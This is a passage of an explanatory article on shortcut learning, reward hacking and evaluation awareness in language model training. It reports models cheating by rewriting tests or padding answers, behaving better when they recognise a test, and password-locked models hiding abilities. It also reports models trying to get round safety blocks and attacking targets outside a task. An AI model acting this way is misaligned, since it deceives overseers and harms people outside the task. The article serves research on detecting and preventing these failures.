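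Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers that combined one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). The resulting misalignment spread more strongly to the same kind of request on another subject than to a different kind of request on the same subject. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was also likely to be a bad finance tutor. The models had learned something more general than false claims about one subject, but its effect still depended on the kind of request.

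A 2026 proposal called the Piggyback Hypothesis identifies a possible cue by tracing emergent misalignment to the tokens of the *chat template*, the fixed markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply should begin. The same markers appear in every fine-tuning example and in later conversations on any subject. If training attaches harmful behaviour to the markers instead of to requests for code, the behaviour can reappear in those later conversations.

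On this account, emergent misalignment would be much closer to a shortcut, because the markers accompany the harmful answers throughout training but do not indicate whether a harmful answer is appropriate. This could be tested by changing the template, which should reduce the misbehaviour, or by adding good answers in the same template, which should weaken the link between the markers and harmful answers, much as counterexamples weaken an ordinary shortcut. However, the markers are identical for tutoring and summarising, so they do not explain the stronger spread that Askin and colleagues found between requests of the same kind.

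## Reinforcement learning continued against an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so training can strengthen a behaviour that is not in the developers' data. At each update, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training makes those that a checker scores above the group's average more likely.

The updated model generates the next batch of answers. A behaviour that scored well appears more often in that batch, so later updates have more chances to reinforce it.

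For a maths problem, the checker can compare the final answer with the known one. For most other work, the checker is a proxy, such as software tests or another language model, and it passes some bad answers. A *hack* is an answer that passes the checker without doing the task, and *reward hacking* is a rise in the proxy reward that comes from hacks. A hack is like a shortcut because it earns reward throughout training but is useless when someone needs the task done.

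### How a rare hack spreads

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 1 per cent are hacks and 69 per cent fail the checker. Each update multiplies the ratio of correct to failing answers by 1.2, and the ratio of hacks to failing answers by 1.5.

| Updates | Correct | Hacks | Pass the checker | Hacks as a share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 31% | 3% |
| 5 | 49% | 5% | 54% | 9% |
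| 10 | 59% | 18% | 78% | 24% |
| 15 | 48% | 45% | 93% | 49% |
| 20 | 25% | 73% | 98% | 74% |

For ten updates the model gets better at the task, although hacks make up a larger share of the passing answers after each update. By then few failing answers remain, so hacks spread mainly by replacing correct answers, and the model gets worse at the task. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when this decline begins.

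The example assumes that the hack has the larger multiplier, which is not always true. If a model could adjust each answer separately, training would favour whichever of two equally rewarded answers was already more common, so a rare hack would become even less common relative to the right answer. The hack can overcome this disadvantage if the same trick works on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a small transformer that learned 64 multiplications. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of the answers that passed.

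With the sampling method commonly used for language models, that share fell by 10 percentage points when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each question, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same wrong answer for all of them. The checker made the same number of errors in both cases. Accepting a wrong answer on one question makes that answer more likely on every question, because all the questions share the same weights, and rejecting it on another makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing the error no longer mattered.

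The effect of training also depends on the share of passing answers that are hacks at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) varied this share in a simple mathematical model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Starting from 10 per cent, correctness and reward both improved. From 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and from 50 per cent it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that read only the last two digits. The model had already learned both correct answers and hacks from examples. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4 per cent of its answers to test questions passed the checker, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

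### Rubrics with weak and strong checkers

Larger models show the same growth on realistic questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

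The researchers compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They judged both against a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which was not used in training. The strong checker agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 per cent of criteria, and the weak one on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the checker had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak checker, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained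 on the medical questions with the weak checker, showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model.

Part of the rise could have occurred because the model had run out of real improvements, so most of the new credits were errors. But the model trained with the weak checker also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. It peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run.

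The weak checker wrongly gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The mix of these mistakes hardly changed during training, and the model produced more of the same kinds of hack rather than new ones.

A reward without an outside checker can fail in a similar way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The reward kept rising with further training while validation performance declined.

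### An experiment with an exact reference score

A panel of language models can itself make mistakes, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. Each request had ten features, and the program could examine all 124,416 possible combinations.

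The true reward combines precision, the share of features cited in the explanation that matter, with recall, the share of deciding features that are cited. The proxy reward depends only on whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it does not penalise irrelevant ones. If three features decide the outcome and the model cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1. The true reward is then 2 × 0.375 × 1/(0.375 + 1), or about 0.55, but the proxy reward is at its maximum.

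After 150 updates against this proxy, the proxy reward on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward fell to 0.639. The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the two runs. Two control runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so neither the model nor the number of updates explains the decline.

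The size of the effect is less certain. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with other software, two different models and various settings. The model trained on the proxy always finished below its control, clearly in seven cases. However, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Such a gap can also mean that the model improved less than its control, not that it became worse.

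### Which checker errors do harm

Another faulty checker in the same experiment used an outdated set of access rules and scored most answers far too low, yet models trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as the controls. It still ranked the answers in nearly the right order, and the update depends mainly on that ranking. A different checker tested only whether the model named the right decision. Almost every answer passed from the start, so 137 of the 150 updates gave the model nothing to learn from, and the true reward drifted to 0.714.

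In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, but consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound working, and its accuracy stopped improving at a moderate level. When the checker instead passed any answer containing "python", the model wrote code and made up its output, and its accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

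The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that starts with very few false passes can still cause a collapse, because the model learns to give answers that produce more false passes. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, but enough of them can still harm training. In the access-rule experiment, a 15 per cent chance of misreading each of ten features affected about 80 per cent of the answers, and true reward fell below its starting value.

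### Overfitting to the training tasks

Held-out performance can also decline when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a security task in simulated computers, where a program checked whether each attempt succeeded. They compared four rewards, all based on this check, and tested each model every 100 training steps on 100 attempts at held-out versions of the task.

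| Reward | Best held-out success | Step of best result | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 200 | 83% |
| Success, with a bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 400 | 75% |
| Success, with a bonus for lower cost | 90% | 300 | 87% |
| Success, with both bonuses | 87% | 200 | 79% |

Training success stayed high in all four runs. Held-out success was 76 per cent before reinforcement learning, so the model with the largest decline ended no better than it began. With 100 attempts per test, a drop from 90 to 75 per cent is unlikely to be chance, but the drops of 3 and 5 points easily could be. Picking the best of ten checkpoints also slightly overstates the peaks. The two largest declines came with the bonus for fewer rounds, which is a proxy, so the run rewarded only for success is the one clean example of overfitting under a correct reward.

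In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on mathematics problems with known answers. For the first five epochs, success improved on both training and validation problems. After that, training success rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent while validation success stayed near 72 per cent.

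The later epochs also made the model's attempts less varied. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average success on a single attempt at two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. *RLoop* (2025) attributes a similar stagnation to the model eventually forgetting how to solve old problems as fast as it learns to solve new ones.

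The training checker's score on held-out questions helps to distinguish reward hacking from overfitting. In the rubric and access-rule experiments, that score kept rising while the reference score stalled or fell, which indicates hacking. In overfitting, even a correct checker's score stalls or falls on held-out questions.

### Predicting when hacking begins

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, such as one that let a model write the tests for its own code. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and varied between repeated runs.

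Sampling more answers per problem makes a rare hack easier to find. If a hack appears once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6 per cent in a group of 16 and 6.2 per cent in a group of 64. Starting with easy problems also made hacking start earlier, possibly because it left the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, until late in training.

The researchers built a simulator to predict when hacking would begin. It tracks how often each problem produces correct answers, hacks and other failures. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems delayed onset by 96.6 per cent on average. The method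 needs example runs in which a detector can already recognise the hack, so it cannot predict the onset of an unknown one.

### Traces of hacking in earlier fine-tuning

A model can also learn a hack before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

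The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one 7-billion-parameter model eventually cheated in 96 per cent of its answers. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, resisted.

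Two further experiments indicate that the cheating examples, not fine-tuning in general, were responsible. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. In three smaller models, they varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Cheating began later with 5 per cent than with 10 or 20 per cent.

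### Better checkers, audits and earlier stopping

Removing the cheating examples also gave the best results on the puzzle, with about 78 per cent solved honestly. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, and honest performance recovered. Telling the model not to change the tests reduced cheating, but honest performance fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40 per cent with the milder wording.

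A stronger checker helps as long as its criteria cover what matters. In the rubric study, about 90 per cent of the rubric weight was for things an answer should include, and very little was for penalising errors or padding. The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong checker against the original model. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

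Developers can audit a checker before training by giving it pairs of answers where they already know which is better. In the access-rule experiment, the checker that ignored padding ranked the worse answer higher in about 21 per cent of pairs, and the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. Developers choosing which errors to fix need to consider their kind as well as their number. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors, and removing the error shared by all questions gave up to 38 percentage points more true accuracy than removing the scattered ones.

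The checker gives a passing answer the same score whether it is right or wrong, so its scores alone cannot reveal hacks during training. Moya and colleagues therefore audited passing answers and adjusted each update to make the hacks they found less likely. On the digit task, correctness rose from 2.2 to 97.2 per cent when they audited every passing answer, and to 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them.

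Early stopping also needs a signal other than the proxy reward, which peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs of the rubric study. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed one that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

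### When longer training still helps

Longer training helps as long as the checker ranks answers correctly and the model can still learn from them. In the access-rule experiment, the models trained with the exact reward came to perform better on rules they had never seen. Reinforcement learning also restored some of the accuracy the card-game models lost in supervised fine-tuning.

Even with a correct checker, the benefit of training depends on which problems it uses. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can do little to extend the range of problems it can solve. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more of the difficult test problems within 256 attempts than it had before reinforcement learning.

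## Why an ordinary held-out test can miss a shortcut

To judge whether more training has helped, developers usually score each checkpoint on held-out examples. When these examples come from the same source as the training data, the shortcut works on most of them too, so a model can raise its score by relying more on the shortcut.

Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer to 95 per cent of the test questions, and a developer compares two checkpoints:

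| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the shortcut is right | 94% | 99% |
| Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Overall score on this test | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Overall score if the shortcut were right half the time | 87.0% | 64.5% |

A developer who goes by the overall score will keep the later checkpoint, which generalises much worse. It scores 5 points higher than the earlier one on questions where the shortcut is right and 50 points lower where the shortcut is wrong, but the test has 19 times as many questions of the first kind. With these accuracies, the later checkpoint has the higher overall score whenever the shortcut is right on more than about 91 per cent of the questions. Adding questions from the same source makes both scores more precise but does not change which is higher.

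The held-out score correctly shows that the later checkpoint makes fewer mistakes on new questions of the same kind. But it would be wrong to use that score to predict its performance in conditions where the shortcut fails more often.

### Shortcuts shared between datasets

A common precaution is to test the model on a dataset from another source. This exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is less reliable in the new dataset.

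Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined ten models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. All ten had trained on SQuAD, a standard set of such questions. Five were among the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on the Hugging Face website, and the researchers trained the rest. Earlier work had found five shortcuts that such models use:

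- choosing words that are close to the question's words in the passage
- choosing the first entity of the right type, such as the first person named when the question asks "who"
- choosing an answer that contains the question's rarer words
- choosing an answer that contains any of the question's words
- choosing an answer of a particular length

For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group. They ranked the models by average reliance on the five shortcuts, then compared this ranking with the rankings by score on SQuAD and on five other datasets.

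The middle column of the table shows how well the rankings agreed. A value of 1 means they put every pair of models in the same order, and 0 means they agreed on only half the pairs. The paper gives two values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts in SQuAD.

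| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Average fall in accuracy without the shortcut, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (the ordinary held-out test) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

SQuAD's own test ordered roughly 85 per cent of the pairs of models the same way as the shortcut ranking. NaturalQuestions matched that ranking on about 55 per cent, hardly better than chance, and tended to rank models higher if they relied more on answer length.

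The choice of dataset also affected which model came first. T5-Large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions but came fifth on SQuAD's own test, where ELECTRA-Large tied for first place. Without the shortcuts, T5-Large's accuracy fell by an average of 4.65 per cent. ELECTRA-Large relied on them least, with a fall of 3.61 per cent.

With only ten models, the differences between the four better tests could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours SQuAD, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same questions. Even so, a developer who chose SearchQA or NaturalQuestions as the out-of-distribution test would have learned very little about these shortcuts.

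The last column suggests one reason, which is that the same shortcut can work in more than one dataset. Models trained on the other datasets also learned shortcuts that work in SQuAD, and those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as strongly as models trained on SQuAD itself. If a shortcut gives the right answer to 95 per cent of the questions in both datasets, the later checkpoint in the first example will score higher on both.

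Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA gave the most informative ranking even though models trained on it learned the shortcuts so strongly. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formats explain the two worst tests. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so scores on these datasets may mostly reflect how well a model handles the format.

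### Reversed rankings of training methods

A shortcut in the data can also mislead researchers about which training method is best. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, where they trained models on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical task, the model reads a story in which people move objects and leave rooms, then has to say where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are.

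Four of the eight datasets they examined had serious shortcuts. In one, Hi-ToM, a simple rule gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The rule was to say where the object was when the outermost person in the question (Nathan, in this example) left the scene. It ignores what the other people believe, yet it worked on 99 per cent of the questions with three or four layers of belief.

The researchers then trained models on ExploreToM, another of the four, and tested them on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning and one in which it gave only an answer. For comparison, they also trained models on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

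| Training method | Trained and tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained and tested on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |

On ExploreToM, every method appeared to teach theory of mind almost perfectly, but accuracy on Hi-ToM fell below its level before training. The three methods also ranked in exactly the opposite order on ExploreToM and OpenToM. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the ranking reversed only partly. Reinforcement learning with reasoning moved from last on ExploreToM to first on OpenToM, but supervised fine-tuning beat the answer-only method on both.

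The ExploreToM scores also failed to show the benefit of a larger model. With supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 96.4 per cent on ExploreToM, slightly more than the larger one, but the larger model scored almost 6 points higher on OpenToM.

The inflated scores are better established than the cause of the reversal. The three methods differ by less than 2 points on ExploreToM, where all of them are close to the maximum. OpenToM also differs from ExploreToM in other ways besides having no known shortcuts, and the researchers did not train on a version of ExploreToM with the shortcuts removed. The fall on Hi-ToM shows that what the models learned did not transfer, but not that they had become worse at theory of mind, since Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own.

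Tests of the OpenToM-trained models on other datasets give better evidence for the OpenToM ranking. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised accuracy from 62.0 to 71.0 per cent on ExploreToM and from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent on ToMATO. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on ExploreToM only to 63.5 per cent and lowered it on ToMATO to 56.8 per cent.

An earlier study by Lu and colleagues, which used Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, concluded that supervised fine-tuning was the better method. Zhong and colleagues disagree with that study and think shortcuts may explain the disagreement.

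A dataset that passes an audit can still contain shortcuts. When researchers edited a few words in each OpenToM story to change the right answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike", the accuracy of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning fell from 83.1 to 66.0 per cent. The accuracy of a model trained using reinforcement learning with reasoning fell from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent. Some of the edited stories were ambiguous, which accounts for part of both falls, but supervised fine-tuning had apparently left the model more dependent on cues that did not determine the answer than reinforcement learning had.

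### Narrowly fine-tuned models as research stand-ins

Safety researchers often need a model with a particular fault, such as a hidden goal or a false belief, to study the fault or test ways of detecting it. The quickest way to make one is to fine-tune an existing model on a small set of examples that all show the fault. They then have to assume that this model resembles one that acquired the fault during ordinary training.

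One reason for doubt is that narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unconstrained. The training loss in the insecure-code experiments depended only on code, so it did not penalise hostile answers to other questions. A developer's usual training mixture of conversations and tasks would include many examples that discourage such answers.

Narrow training can also make the fault unnaturally prominent. Researchers who had fine-tuned models on documents containing a false fact noticed that the models sometimes mentioned it in loosely related conversations. In an informal analysis of the models' internal activity, they found traces of the fact before anyone had asked about it. This made the models too easy a test for detection methods, because a method could succeed by picking up the traces of narrow training, then fail on a model that had acquired the same belief in another way. Testing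 the method on other narrowly fine-tuned models would not reveal the problem, because they would all have similar traces.

The fault may also be easier to remove. Researchers studying "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, found in a small test that the hiding was more fragile when they added it by fine-tuning than when they trained a model from scratch to do it. One of them guesses that their main experiments therefore underestimated the number of examples needed to recover the ability by a factor of two to ten. Askin and colleagues' misaligned models, which mostly recovered after one epoch of good answers, may have been fragile in the same way, but they were not compared with a model that had become misaligned in ordinary training.

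Defenders of the method reply that some real training is narrow. Companies let customers fine-tune models on their own small datasets, so experiments on narrow fine-tuning apply directly to those products. The later stages of a developer's training are also much narrower than pretraining, and may cause some of the same problems.

A second reply is that a result can carry over if researchers understand its cause. In *subliminal learning*, for example, one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. A theory of why this happens predicts the effect under any training procedure that meets certain conditions.

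Researchers can also make the stand-in more realistic by mixing the special examples with ordinary data. In the false-fact work, models trained on such a mix still treated the fact as true, but it seemed less prominent. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiments are even closer to ordinary practice, because the few cheating examples got into the fine-tuning data by accident.

### Tests that resemble the training environments

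A model that behaves well in safety tests may not behave well in use if the tests resemble the environments in which it trained. Suppose training repeatedly puts a model in artificial scenarios with a tempting chance to cheat, and rewards it for not cheating. The rules "do not cheat" and "do not cheat in scenarios like these" fit this training equally well, and testing the model on new scenarios of the same kind cannot show which one it learned. If it learned the narrower rule, it uses the signs of an artificial scenario as a shortcut for deciding when not to cheat.

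In one worrying version of this hypothesis, developers find bad behaviour in a new kind of scenario and train against it, but the model only learns to treat that scenario as another test and behaves the same elsewhere. Real use will always differ from training in some ways, because developers train mostly on tasks that are easy to grade and later tasks contain signs of their date, such as new software versions. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces this pattern in a deployed model.

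However, developers have measured how often models show signs of recognising a test, and they publish the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment. It did so more often when the scenario was strange. Anthropic said its scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic, but that the model was still safe.

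Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often identified them as tests. The set consisted of many similar versions of only three scenarios, according to the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model recognises tests more often than it mentions them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns, its internal activity showed signs that it recognised a test but its text did not mention one. The model mentioned a test in only 1.1 per cent of turns. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

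### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

These rates do not show how a model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Claude Mythos 5.2's system card comes closer, because it counts only cases where a judge model linked the internal signs to a specific choice. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card contains little information about whether recognising the test made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

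Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test are more informative. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with tests in Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less often and its misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that removing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

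A simpler experiment changed only the prompt. In November 2026, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

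Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other planted scenarios, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. The narrower rule would predict this pattern. However, peralice calls the findings tentative, and chose the added line because it seemed most likely to have an effect.

### Tests built after training

One way to make tests less like training is to build them afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the other, the model encounters a warning or an access restriction. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of trials and Astra in 19 per cent.

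These results are evidence that Astra's better behaviour extends beyond the exact scenarios in its training, but they do not rule out a general response to anything that looks like a test. OpenAI warns that zero failures on a test do not show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. It also suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like tests it saw during training.

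The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also tried a more realistic comparison, in which each model wrote a new final turn for 54,218 past internal coding tasks. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion of a test therefore does not explain the improvement, but Astra could still have recognised tests without saying so, and this could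 have contributed.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, if a model assumes its actions can do no harm in an artificial setting. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks, so the test may overstate the risk in real use. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

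## How to test a fine-tuned model and choose its checkpoint

A developer can check a fine-tuned model for shortcuts by comparing its score with that of a simple rule. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to classify support agents' answers to customers' questions as correct or incorrect. Half of the 10,000 training answers are correct. Of the correct answers, 90 per cent are longer than 100 words, and 90 per cent of the incorrect ones are shorter. The model scores 93 per cent on held-out answers, but a rule that labels an answer correct only if it is longer than 100 words would score 90 per cent.

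### Candidate cues and conflict tests

The developer first lists cues that could predict the label without determining it, such as length, numbered steps, polite phrases and expressions of doubt. The developer then counts how often each cue appears with each label in the training data to see which cues could work as shortcuts. Published tests are a source of further candidates. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and found biases related to length, expressed confidence, agreement with the user, the order of the answers and the style of particular language models.

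For length, the conflict test consists of short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The developer also collects agreeing items (long correct answers and short incorrect ones) and calculates:

accuracy gap = accuracy on agreeing items − accuracy on conflicting items

A large positive gap suggests that the model favours long answers, and a negative gap suggests that it favours short ones. Fein and colleagues found both patterns when they gave reward models a choice between an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded. An older model was much more likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded than when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the training data, were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded.

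A gap can also come from a different cue that often appears alongside the listed one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to models that compare two answers to a question about an image. The models were far more accurate when the more informative answer was also the right one. More informative answers are usually longer, but 61 to 83 per cent of the gap remained when the researchers made the two answers equally long, so a developer who tested only length would have misidentified the main problem.

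### Changing one cue at a time

A more direct test edits a single cue and counts how often the model's answer changes. The developer takes 500 short answers, pads each with sentences that repeat what it has already said, and calculates:

flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*′)]

Here *N* is the number of items, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's verdict on an original item and *f*(*xᵢ*′) is its verdict after the edit. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. In the example, padding changes 125 of the 500 verdicts, so the flip rate is 25 per cent.

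That number means little without a comparison, because a model may change its answer after any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a model's answer changed in 14.9 per cent of them. When they only reworded a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 per cent. The developer therefore also rewords the 500 answers, changing a similar share of the words without changing the length. This changes 7 per cent of the verdicts. Subtracting that from the first number gives an *excess flip rate* for length of 18 percentage points.

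The direction of the changes matters too. Of the 125 changes after padding, 115 go from "incorrect" to "correct", which is consistent with a preference for length. The changes after rewording are split evenly between the two directions. Flip rates also don't measure changes in confidence. If padding raises the model's probability that an answer is correct from 0.6 to 0.9, the verdict stays the same, so Yang and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities as well.

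If another language model does the padding, it may also correct spelling or improve the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to cancel these side effects. The developer asks the rewriting model to pad the answer and then to shorten the padded version, and compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the padded version with the original. Both rewrites then have corrected spelling, so the correction does not affect the comparison. The method works if padding and shortening have the same side effects and those effects do not interact with the cue.

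Padding that adds no information should never change a verdict, but other cues may carry some legitimate information. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict whether a person would believe a claim, given the person's age, gender or education. To test for shortcuts, it selected claims that the groups had believed equally often. Knowing a person's group does not help predict belief in those claims, so a model whose predictions change with the group is relying on a stereotype.

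### The base model and a matched control

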